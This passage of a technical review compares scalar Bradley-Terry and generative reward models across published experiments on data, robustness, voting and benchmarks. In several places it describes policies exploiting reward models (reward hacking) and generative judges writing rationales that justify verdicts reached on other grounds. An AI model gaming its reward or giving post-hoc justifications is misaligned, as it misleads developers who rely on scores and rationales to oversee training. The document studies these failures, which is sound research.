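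Developers could also compare pairs that differ in whatever the existing data covers worst, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. In the example, nine comparisons of B with C would cut the chance of a misleading majority from 27% to about 7%, which thousands more comparisons of A with B could not do.

Pessimism is harder to apply to a neural network because the network's features change during training and its uncertainty can't be measured exactly. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute, but Song and colleagues showed that a small KL divergence does not guarantee coverage.

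### Unfamiliar prompts and richer labels

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tests coverage in practice by optimising a policy against reward models on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. The policy and the reward models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on preferences from the same source as the new prompts, supplied the gold reward.

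GRM and ODIN, two existing defences against reward hacking, each failed in one of the two settings, PPO and best-of-N selection. GRM is a scalar reward model that is also trained to generate text (despite the abbreviation, it isn't a generative reward model). With GRM, gold reward rose under PPO but fell as best-of-N selected from more answers. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length. With ODIN, gold reward rose modestly under best-of-N but fell under PPO, so correcting for length alone was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

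The researchers then added ratings of single answers on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Rating correctness and verbosity separately makes a reward model less likely to confuse the two. When the researchers averaged the scores of a Bradley-Terry model and a separately trained attribute model, gold reward rose steadily in both settings. But attribute ratings are scarce, and the attribute model was weak. Under best-of-N, the combination did worse than a Bradley-Terry model alone.

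Training the Bradley-Terry and attribute scores on one shared network worked best. After joint training, the Bradley-Terry score did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. The attribute ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the network's internal representation of answers, which the Bradley-Terry score also uses. The evidence is modest because it comes from 2-billion-parameter models and a single gold model, but it suggests that a Bradley-Terry model can become more robust on unfamiliar prompts without written reasoning.

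### How far large and curated datasets take scalar models

If scalar reward models are limited by their data, better data should improve them. Two groups tested this in 2025 with millions of comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million of them. They trained eight reward models of up to 8 billion parameters using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The best averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the strongest earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. It also beat the generative reward models in their comparison on every benchmark where both had a score.

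Selection mattered more than volume. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the small starting set. A model trained on only 290,000 selected pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

People did the most valuable part of the selection. In a test on the first round of data, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The annotators' labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and language models to check facts and code.

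Language models judged most of the data, guided by similar pairs that people had already labelled. Liu and colleagues also sought new pairs resembling those the current reward model got wrong, which is close in spirit to Zhu and colleagues' advice about poorly covered comparisons. Much of the public data was mislabelled. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs they had discarded and added them to the training set, the average rose from 85.8% to 88.6%.

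The training labels for these models contain knowledge from search engines, code execution and language models acting as judges, so the models' success doesn't show that comparisons alone are enough. The scalar model learned to reproduce those labels without running the checks itself.

That may be why they remained weaker on problems that reward careful checking. JudgeBench is a benchmark of difficult answer pairs, and Liu and colleagues compared their models on it with language models acting as judges, including o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025:

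| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model, 26 million pairs | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Same model with reversed pairs added | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |

The scalar models were well ahead of o3-mini on knowledge and slightly ahead on mathematics, but far behind on reasoning and coding. They easily beat GPT-4o, which is also generative but lacks o3-mini's reasoning training, so being generative was not enough for a judge to beat the scalar models.

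Most of these results measure accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, which is weak evidence about reward hacking. Liu and colleagues also report best-of-N results on five tasks with checkable answers. For almost every model and task, the selected answers kept improving as N grew. This is encouraging, but best-of-N searches for high-reward answers much less aggressively than policy training does.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took a cheaper route to scale and used votes on internet forums as preference labels. They collected 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and trained Bradley-Terry models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them. The benefit of more data depended on the kind of test:

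- On pairs where the worse answer contains a planted error or drifts off topic, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, larger models improved on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor larger models gave a consistent improvement.

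Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on subjective tests partly to style. As their models grew, they became more neutral about length and formatting, but some of the human and AI judges behind those tests favour longer, richer answers. A model can therefore score lower because it no longer shares the judges' bias.

They also suggest that some weaknesses that policies exploit come from too little training data. The steady progress on deliberately flawed answers supports this, but people or models wrote those answers in advance, and a policy in training can find flaws that the test doesn't include.

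The variety of topics mattered surprisingly little. In a preliminary comparison using 800,000 pairs from each source, a reward model trained on StackExchange data scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%. So good labels on a narrow subject did better than noisier labels on many subjects, at least on benchmarks of general preference. Coverage in Zhu and colleagues' sense depends on which qualities the compared answers differ in, and mathematical answers can differ in correctness, clarity and completeness, as other answers can.

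Wang and colleagues then trained their models on sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human-labelled comparisons. The forum data helped most when human labels were scarcest, with gains of more than 10% on some tests. Forum votes can therefore make up for part of a shortage of human labels, which gives scalar models some of the data efficiency that Hong and colleagues claim for generative ones.

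## How a generative reward model reaches a verdict

The simplest generative reward model is an ordinary chat model prompted with a user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction to choose the better one. The model writes an assessment of the answers and ends with the letter of the better one. This method, called LLM-as-a-judge, needs no preference pairs because a chat model has already learned a good deal about what people want from an answer. But the model's verdicts often differ from those of human annotators, so researchers usually train it further on preference pairs.

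### Two design choices

Reward models differ in the form of their output and in whether they write out their reasoning first. Researchers have tried all four combinations.

Most scalar models output a number without writing any text. A standard Bradley-Terry model scores one answer at a time, while PairRM reads two answers together and outputs a single number whose sign determines the winner. CLoud (Critique-out-Loud) also has a scalar head, but it first writes a critique of the answer, and the head scores the answer with that critique as part of its input.

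Other models generate their verdict as text. Mahan and colleagues built GenRM, which outputs a letter immediately, and CoT-GenRM, which writes a chain of thought (CoT) first. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name that also outputs its letter immediately. Think-RM, from Hong and colleagues, writes a rationale that often exceeds 1,000 tokens. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own criteria for each prompt, then writes a critique, and then assigns grades.

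| Output | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Number from a scalar head | Bradley-Terry models, PairRM | CLoud |
| Verdict in words | GenRM, GRAM | LLM-as-a-judge, CoT-GenRM, Think-RM, DeepSeek-GRM |

A pointwise model judges one answer at a time, and a pairwise model compares two. Most models that give verdicts in words are pairwise. DeepSeek-GRM is harder to classify. Its developers call it pointwise because it grades each answer from 1 to 10, but it reads all the answers to a prompt together. An answer's grade can therefore depend on the other answers, and grades from separate readings can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

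### Turning a verdict into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a pairwise judge only produces a winner. One solution is to compare each of the policy's answers with a reference answer to the same prompt. GRAM does this and uses the probability of the verdict token as the reward. Because judges often favour whichever answer comes first, GRAM reads the pair in both orders and averages:

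reward = [ P(A wins, new answer shown as A) + P(B wins, new answer shown as B) ] / 2

If the new answer's probability of winning is 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its reward is 0.75.

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probability it assigns to that verdict depends on the rationale it happened to write. Developers can therefore sample many rationales and use the share that favour an answer as that answer's reward. If 24 of 32 rationales favour the new answer, its reward is 0.75.

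Mahan and colleagues point out that either kind of probability can replace a Bradley-Terry score in PPO once converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.75 becomes 1.10. The conversion matters most when the judge is nearly certain. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to a probability reward but 2.3 to a log-odds reward, so log-odds give a policy a much stronger incentive to keep raising the probability. A unanimous vote would have infinite log-odds, so developers who count votes also need to cap the reward.

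DeepSeek-GRM needs no reference, because a program can extract the grades from its text. With only ten possible grades, ties are common, so its developers sample several readings, shuffling the answers each time, and add up the grades. With 32 readings, an answer's total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, so it can separate answers that a single reading would grade equally.

Hong and colleagues dispense with both references and grades. Their judge compares every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt, which takes six comparisons for a group of four. Each result becomes a difference d_ij, which is positive if answer i beat answer j, and d_ji is the same number with the opposite sign. For a group of G answers,

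advantage of answer i = [ (1/G) Σ_j d_ij ] / √( Σ d² / (2G(G − 1)) )

where the sum under the root covers all ordered pairs. This is GRPO's formula whenever each d_ij equals the difference between two scores, but it also works when no such scores exist. Suppose every win counts as 1. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, the advantages are 0.94, 0 and −0.94. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

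One version of Think-RM also grades the strength of each preference on a six-step scale and uses that grade as the difference. The version that outputs only a winner divides each result by the length of the rationale, assuming that longer reasoning indicates a closer comparison. A verdict reached in 500 tokens then counts four times as much as one reached in 2,000. But a rationale may also be long because the answers themselves are long or technical, so this weighting could discount comparisons that aren't close.

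### Training on verdicts alone

GenRM takes a prompt and two answers as input, and training raises the probability of the letter that matches the annotator's choice. This is ordinary next-token training with a single token to predict.

GRAM adds an earlier training stage that needs no labels. Wang and colleagues first trained the model to write two different answers to each prompt, so that it would learn how answers relate to prompts and to one another, and then trained it on verdicts. In one test, they used 100,000 unlabelled pairs followed by 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. The model predicted preferences between summaries with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a model that skipped the unlabelled stage. A developer could probably attach a scalar head after that stage instead, so the gain may not depend on a generative verdict.

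### Where rationales come from

Training a judge to reason requires rationales, but most preference datasets contain only labels. Developers can have a stronger model write the rationales, or they can show a model the correct verdict and have it write a justification, a method called post-rationalisation. The judge then learns to reproduce both the rationale and the verdict.

Mahan and colleagues found that post-rationalisation worked well on pairs like those in training but left the judge less accurate on RewardBench than it had been before training. They suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the judge would have written itself, so that on unfamiliar tasks it had to continue from reasoning unlike any it had been trained on. Rationales from GPT-4 caused a similar problem, which shrank when the judge was then trained on its own rationales. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 69.6%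 after the GPT-4 round to 78.3% two rounds later.

The judge can also write its own training rationales from the start. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Mahan and colleagues adapted, the judge writes a rationale and a verdict for each pair. The developers discard every rationale that led to the wrong verdict, train the judge on the rest, and repeat the cycle.

This filter is weaker for preferences than for mathematics, because bad reasoning leads to the right letter half the time but rarely to the right number. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 40% of pairs and guesses on the other 60%. The filter keeps all of the sound rationales and half of the guesses, so 43% of the rationales it keeps are lucky guesses. This may partly explain why training on filtered rationales barely changed the judge's accuracy in Mahan and colleagues' main experiment.

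They got better results by also using the discarded rationales. Their STaR-DPO method pairs a rationale that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict, and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The loss is

loss = −ln σ( s_good − s_bad ), with s = β · ln( π / π₀ )

Here π is the probability that the judge in training assigns to a rationale and its verdict, π₀ is the probability under the judge it started from, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to rationales instead of answers, with each rationale scored by how much more likely training has made it. Mahan and colleagues therefore also used a Bradley-Terry likelihood to train their most successful generative judge.

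### Think-RM: long rationales, then reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues wanted a judge that reasons for thousands of tokens. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which didn't reason at that length, and used a two-stage method.

In the first, they took about 10,000 human-labelled pairs and had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, write ten rationales for each. They kept the longest rationale whose verdict matched the label and dropped pairs where none matched. This left about 6,000 examples for the version that picks a winner and 4,000 for the graded version. They then trained Llama to imitate these rationales. Choosing the longest correct rationale gave higher accuracy on every benchmark than choosing the shortest.

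The second stage trains the judge as the policy, using reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each pair, the judge writes eight rationales with verdicts. Each verdict earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect, except that in the graded version, a verdict with the right winner but the wrong strength earns 0.5. Accuracy mostly rose, and the rationales became shorter. For the version that picks a winner, their average length on RewardBench fell from about 2,270 tokens to 1,420.

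The teacher complicates any comparison between Think-RM and a Bradley-Terry model. Both may train on the same 6,000 labels, but Think-RM also learns from 6,000 long rationales written by the teacher, a model four times its size. A Bradley-Terry model has no obvious way to use the rationales.

### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria written for each prompt

DeepSeek-GRM is based on the idea that a judge should first decide what matters for a given prompt. A preliminary experiment supported this only in part. When Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek asked GPT-4o to write its own principles before grading, its accuracy on a difficult set of chat answers stayed at about 76%. When they supplied only principles that had earlier led to correct grades, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles, and to 68.0% with the selected ones. But they used the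 correct labels to select these principles, so some may simply have favoured the right answer.

Liu and colleagues concluded that a generative reward model has to learn to write good principles, and they trained Gemma-2-27B in two stages. In the first stage, it learned to imitate principles, critiques and grades from DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model. They discarded examples in which DeepSeek-V2.5 picked the wrong winner. They also discarded pairs that it judged correctly on all three attempts, because those were too easy to teach much. For some attempts, they told DeepSeek-V2.5 which answer was best.

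The next stage was GRPO, again with the judge as the policy. The judge received a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer a strictly higher grade than all the others and −1 otherwise, so a tie for the highest grade counted as a failure. A fairly strong KL penalty was necessary because, with a weak one, the judge's performance collapsed on some test categories, such as harmlessness.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used a similar reinforcement learning method. It failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but succeeded with a related model that already had reasoning training, and they concluded that generative reward models need a starting model that reasons. Think-RM and DeepSeek-GRM both started from models without such training, but they were trained to imitate rationales before reinforcement learning. A generative reward model probably needs either a starting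 model with reasoning training or this imitation stage.

### How close the two kinds are

The GRAM paper uses a short derivation to show that generative and Bradley-Terry training are less different than they seem. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then converts the logits to probabilities. If the only options are A and B, the probability of A is σ(Z_A − Z_B), where Z_A and Z_B are their logits. When A is the preferred answer, the next-token loss is −ln σ(Z_A − Z_B), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of scores.

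Wang and colleagues also use label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 1 − ε for the correct letter instead of 1. Write Δ for Z_A − Z_B. The smoothed loss is

(1 − ε) · [ −ln σ(Δ) ] + ε · [ −ln σ(−Δ) ]

Since −ln σ(−Δ) equals −ln σ(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to

−ln σ(Δ) + εΔ

The result is a regularised Bradley-Terry loss, in which the extra term penalises large gaps. With ε = 0.1, the value used for GRAM, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln 9 (about 2.2), where the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance. Without the extra term, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. A developer could add the same term to the loss of a scalar model.

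The architecture is similar too. A token's logit is the dot product of the network's internal representation h and that token's weights, so the difference between the logits for A and B is (w_A − w_B)·h, the same form as a scalar head's score. A judge that outputs its letter without reasoning is therefore very close to PairRM, except that its head starts from pretrained weights instead of new ones.

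The judge still differs from a standard Bradley-Terry model in two ways. It computes each logit from both answers, so Z_A can change when answer A is compared with a different answer, and preferences can form cycles. It also starts with some ability to do the task because it has already learned what the tokens A and B mean. If GRAM or GenRM proves more robust than a Bradley-Terry model, the improvement must come from these differences or from extra training data, since the basic loss is the same. Written reasoning is a bigger departure from Bradley-Terry, especially in models trained with reinforcement learning on whether their verdicts are correct.

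### Reasons to expect robustness

Hong and colleagues attribute the robustness of generative models to knowledge from pretraining, although scalar models start with that knowledge too. Further training can also damage that knowledge in a generative model, as it did with post-rationalisation. DeepSeek-GRM's developers protected it by mixing in general instruction data, which made up more than 80% of the examples in the imitation stage. Without this data, the average benchmark score after that stage was 63.3 instead of 68.8.

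The GRAM paper, by Wang and colleagues, argues instead that a scalar model overfits because mapping an answer to a number is too easy for a capable network. On this account, a generative judge has to handle instructions and two answers at once, and the harder task forces it to learn something more general. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as an interpretation of its accuracy results and doesn't test it in isolation.

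A judge can write out reasonable criteria and still overlook what the user asked for, even though the criteria are meant to make it consider the request. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asked for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer named two, and the other named three in a fuller sentence. An untrained judge worked through six criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, found the longer answer better on several of them, and chose it. The STaR-DPO judge took into account that the user had asked for two and correctly chose the shorter answer.

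Reasoning also gives the judge more computation per verdict, which it can use to check a proof or trace a program. The benefit depends on having something to check. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model with no special training as a judge, on 300 RewardBench items. It scored 95.6% on reasoning questions and 73.3% on safety questions, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8% and 88.0% on the full set. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA put the cost of one generative judgement at more than 100 times that of a scalar score, and considered their generative models much less practical for training policies.

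### What voting can and cannot correct

A generative reward model that samples its reasoning can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses, so developers can combine many verdicts. A standard Bradley-Terry model returns the same score every time, so running it repeatedly doesn't help.

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right on a certain pair, and takes five independent votes. The majority is right if at least three votes are:

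10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Five votes thus raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, and 31 votes would raise it to about 87%. But if an input misleads the judge 60% of the time, each vote is right only 40% of the time. By the same calculation, five votes then lower accuracy to 32%, and 31 votes would lower it to about 13%.

Voting makes a judge more consistent, including on pairs it usually gets wrong. If four-fifths of a benchmark's pairs are ordinary and one-fifth are misleading, five votes raise overall accuracy from 56% to about 61%, but this average hides a drop in accuracy on the misleading pairs. Training steers a policy towards answers that mislead the judge, and extra votes make the judge reward those answers more reliably.

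Measured gains from voting suggest that inputs on which a judge is usually wrong are common. With 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM's average benchmark score rose from 67.9 to 71.0. If the judge had been right 67.9% of the time on every pair, 32 votes would have raised its accuracy to roughly 98%. Most of its errors must therefore come from inputs on which it is usually wrong. Mahan and colleagues gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points from 32 votes. When Hong and colleagues took 16 votes from ordinary reasoning judges, accuracy on held-out pairs changed by between −0.9 and 2.1 points.

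Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek improved on simple voting by adding a meta reward model, which predicts whether a rationale has led to a correct verdict. Counting only the half of 32 votes that this model rated highest raised the average score from 71.0 to 72.8. The meta reward model is itself a scalar model, so the most accurate version of DeepSeek-GRM relies on a scalar head to select its rationales, and a policy could in principle learn to exploit that head too.

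### Whether the rationale causes the verdict

Writing a rationale before the verdict affects verdicts overall. When Mahan and colleagues asked an untrained Llama model for an immediate verdict, it agreed with the labels 52% of the time, barely above chance. When it reasoned first and voted 32 times, it agreed 68% of the time. Voting usually adds only a few points, so most of that gain must come from the reasoning.

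A generative reward model's rationale may not be what produced its verdict. The clearest sign comes from a version of CLoud that Liu and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-27B. When they sampled several critiques of each answer, the critiques varied a lot but the scores hardly changed, and eight votes raised the average benchmark score by only 0.3 points. The scalar head seems to have based its score mainly on the answer itself. Alternatively, the scores could have been stable because the critiques differed in wording but agreed in substance.

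In post-rationalisation, the model is given the verdict before it writes its reasoning, so the verdict shapes the reasoning instead of resulting from it. Liu and colleagues found that when they told the larger model which answer was best while generating DeepSeek-GRM's training data, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge that imitates such examples learns to produce text that fits a verdict, which is easier than learning to work one out.

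The later stages of training do little to correct this. STaR filtering, STaR-DPO and the reinforcement learning stages of Think-RM and DeepSeek-GRM all judge a rationale by its verdict alone. A judge can therefore get full reward by first picking an answer, perhaps for its length or confidence, and then writing a sensible argument for it. Changing the rationale while keeping the answers fixed would directly test whether the verdict depends on the rationale. Without such a test, a developer who reads rationales to find out why a policy's answers score well may be reading a justification that did not affect the score.

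## Accuracy of the two kinds when trained on the same preferences

Researchers don't need to train a policy to test whether generative reward models need less data or handle unfamiliar inputs better, because both questions are about the reward model's accuracy. They train a Bradley-Terry model and a generative one on the same preference pairs, then count how often each picks the better answer in new pairs. In comparisons from 2024 and 2025, the generative models that produced good reasoning before their verdict were usually more accurate on unfamiliar pairs. Whether they needed less data is less clear, because most of them also learned from something other than the shared labels.

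### What RewardBench and RM-Bench measure

Researchers usually test a reward model first on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data, then on unfamiliar pairs from public benchmarks. Each benchmark item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, so guessing scores 50%.

The 2024 benchmark RewardBench has four categories: chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA no longer considered it a good test of the strongest reward models. The best ones scored above 95%, and some pairs of answers contained accidental clues. In mathematics, for example, the better answers put the result in a typeset box, while the worse ones put it after an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could do very well or very badly on format alone. GPT-4 had also chosen the better answer in some of the difficult chat pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's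 judgements.

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and its pairs are harder to tell apart. For the chat pairs, its developers took a good answer from GPT-4o and inserted an error, sometimes by changing a single word, and people then checked both versions. The benchmark also varies the style of answers, which can be concise, longer, or longer with headings, bold text and lists. The correct answer has the richer style in "easy" pairs and the plainer style in "hard" pairs, so a reward model that simply gives longer answers higher scores will fail the hard ones.

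### Level on familiar pairs, far apart on new ones

Mahan and colleagues built all their reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They ran the comparison on two datasets: UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 preference pairs about general instructions, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The table compares their Bradley-Terry model with GenRM, which gives an immediate verdict, and the STaR-DPO judge, which reasons first. The untrained judge is the same Llama model, prompted to reason. All figures are percentages, and the paper reports two different figures for the untrained judge on RewardBench.

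| Training pairs | Test pairs | Bradley-Terry | GenRM | STaR-DPO | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 73–74 | 73–74 | 73.9 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | under 78.9 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 75.2 or 77.8 |
| UltraInteract | Same source | about 94 | about 94 | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning only | under 50 | 70.8 | 87.2 | 76.6 |

On pairs like those in training, the Bradley-Terry model was as accurate as the reasoning judge when both were trained on one dataset, and more accurate when both were trained on the other. With this much data, written reasoning did not improve accuracy on such pairs.

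After training on UltraFeedback, the STaR-DPO judge led GenRM by 3 points on RewardBench. The difference came mostly from safety, where the judge scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. GenRM did about as well in the other three categories. Voting may also explain the lead. The STaR-DPO scores come from 32 votes, and Mahan and colleagues put the gain from voting at 3.8 points on RewardBench. If that figure applies to the STaR-DPO judge, it would have scored about 78.1% with a single vote, slightly less than GenRM.

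The gap after training on UltraInteract is too large for voting to explain. The Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so it must have relied on some feature that favored the worse answers in those pairs. That feature may have been format, given the clues Wang and colleagues describe, but Mahan and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Written reasoning accounts for only part of that gap. GenRM writes no reasoning, yet it scored more than 20 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model. PairRM also reads both answers together but has a scalar head, and it did worse than GenRM, which suggests that GenRM's pretrained output layer helped. Adding reasoning with 32 votes raised the score by another 16 points.

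The post-rationalised judge matched STaR-DPO on familiar pairs but fell below the untrained judge on RewardBench after both training sets. Mahan and colleagues blame rationales unlike the judge's own, but two details in their paper complicate that explanation:

- The post-rationalised judge trained with a learning rate 20 times that of the STaR-DPO judge. Larger updates can erase more of what a model already knows, so the learning rate may have caused some of the damage.
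- When they started a judge on rationales from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it scored 77.1% on RewardBench after the first round. Two further rounds on its own rationales should have helped, but the score fell to 63.4%. Accuracy on familiar pairs stayed near 70% throughout.

A developer who checked only familiar pairs would have missed both declines.

### Six thousand pairs and long reasoning

Hong and colleagues used a tenth as many labels. They also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their pairs came from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset in which human annotators chose between two answers and wrote down their reasons. After filtering, about 6,000 pairs remained for the models that only pick a winner.

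The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model, two judges that write short rationales, and Think-RM. One short-rationale judge imitated the annotators' written reasons, and the other imitated brief explanations from QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that also supplied Think-RM's long rationales. The tests included RewardBench, RM-Bench, and HelpSteer3-Preference, a newer dataset with similar sources but harder and more varied prompts.

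| Reward model | HelpSteer2 (familiar) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 67.5 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 63.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Short rationales, from people | 81.0 | 72.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Short rationales, from QwQ-32B | 76.1 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Think-RM, imitation only | 74.9 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Think-RM, with reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

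On RM-Bench, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher than both judges that wrote short rationales. On RewardBench, those judges scored higher on safety (88.0% and 85.1%, against 76.4% for the Bradley-Terry model) but lower on reasoning (76.3% and 73.2%, against 80.7%). Mahan and colleagues' judge also had its largest advantage in safety. The Llama chat model was already fairly good at recognizing which requests to refuse, and a judge that still writes text may retain more of that ability than a scalar model does, though neither group tested this.

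Long reasoning improved accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, especially in mathematics, where Think-RM scored 72.3% on RM-Bench and the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.5%. On code they scored 54.7% and 53.9%, not much better than guessing. Voting over many short rationales worked less well. Sixteen votes from the judge trained on QwQ-32B's explanations reached 68.6% on RM-Bench using about 6,300 tokens per pair, while Think-RM used about 1,800.

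The size of the lead depends on how the scores are averaged. The Think-RM paper reports a lead of 8% on RM-Bench in its abstract, but the scores it gives are 6.8 points apart. Those scores also give more weight to mathematics and safety, which have more items. If the four categories count equally, as they do in the NVIDIA results, the lead shrinks to 5.5 points (71.2% against 65.7%), which is still a substantial gain from 6,000 labels.

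The results on familiar pairs are less certain. Judging by the reported percentages, the HelpSteer2 test set has about 350 pairs, so each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The 0.6-point lead of the judge trained on QwQ-32B's short rationales is a difference of only two pairs.

### Whether the data were really equal

Hong and colleagues trained every model on the same labelled pairs, but the generative models also learned from rationales. An annotator's note that an answer "gets the date wrong" carries more information than a label marking it as the worse answer. The two short-rationale judges, which differ mainly in who wrote the rationales, show how much this can matter. On familiar pairs, the judge trained on annotators' rationales scored almost 5 points higher than the one trained on QwQ-32B's. Hong and colleagues call such human rationales prohibitively expensive to collect,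 so the 81.0% accuracy of the judge trained on them is not evidence that generative models save human effort.

Think-RM instead learned first from a teacher, QwQ-32B. Imitating the teacher's long rationales produced the whole gain on RM-Bench but left the judge slightly less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on familiar pairs. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge for agreeing with the human labels, then raised accuracy on familiar pairs from 74.9% to 81.5% but did not improve accuracy on RM-Bench. So the judge seems to have become more accurate on unfamiliar pairs mostly by imitating the teacher, and to have learned mainly these particular annotators' preferences from the labels.

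The teacher's knowledge alone does not fully explain the gain, because the short rationales from QwQ-32B brought no such improvement. Think-RM appears to have learned to work through problems at length. The Bradley-Terry model could still learn from the same teacher by training on many thousands of extra pairs labeled by QwQ-32B. The Skywork-Reward-V2 results suggest that this might work well, since language models judged most of its training data. Hong and colleagues did not include such a control.

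A different problem is that their filter dropped the roughly 4,000 pairs on which QwQ-32B never matched the human label. Some were probably mislabelled, and removing those helps every model. Some may have been ties, which a model that must pick a winner cannot use. In the rest, the annotators would have seen something that QwQ-32B consistently missed or weighted differently. A Bradley-Terry model can learn from these last pairs because it needs only the label, but a judge that imitates rationales has no suitable rationale to learn from.

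The filter therefore favours judges that reason like QwQ-32B. A developer with 10,000 labelled pairs could also have trained a Bradley-Terry model on all the usable pairs. A fairer test of data efficiency would have let each kind of model use the full set in the way that suited it best.

### Whether Bradley-Terry models need more data

Hong and colleagues attribute the Bradley-Terry model's lower scores to the small training set, but results at one size cannot show how sensitive a model is to size. An experiment could test this by training both kinds of model on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from the same source and comparing how their scores change.

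The Think-RM paper contains a partial substitute, because its models that grade the strength of a preference trained on about 4,000 pairs instead of 6,000. With the smaller set, accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 3.1 points lower for the Bradley-Terry model, 1.9 points lower for Think-RM and about half a point lower for the short-rationale judges, which fits the premise. On RM-Bench, however, Think-RM lost more than the Bradley-Terry model did (2.7 points against 2.0), and on RewardBench the Bradley-Terry model did slightly better with fewer pairs. The filter also selected the two sets differently, and Hong and colleagues advise against comparing them directly.

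Wang and colleagues offer better evidence, since they trained both kinds on four datasets of different sizes. They had collected HelpSteer3-Preference themselves, with more than 40,000 pairs judged by specialist annotators. Their Bradley-Terry models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The generative ones started from a 49-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had derived from that Llama model and trained to reason. These are single readings, without voting:

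| Training data | Pairs | Bradley-Terry, RM-Bench | Generative, RM-Bench | Bradley-Terry, JudgeBench | Generative, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| HelpSteer3, English only | 32,413 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

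The pair counts include some ties, which the researchers left out when training the Bradley-Terry models. Moving from HelpSteer2 to the full HelpSteer3 set more than quadrupled the data. The Bradley-Terry model gained about as much as the generative model on RM-Bench (1.2 points versus 1.0) and less on JudgeBench (0.3 versus 3.1). It should have gained more than the generative model if a shortage of comparisons had been holding it back in particular.

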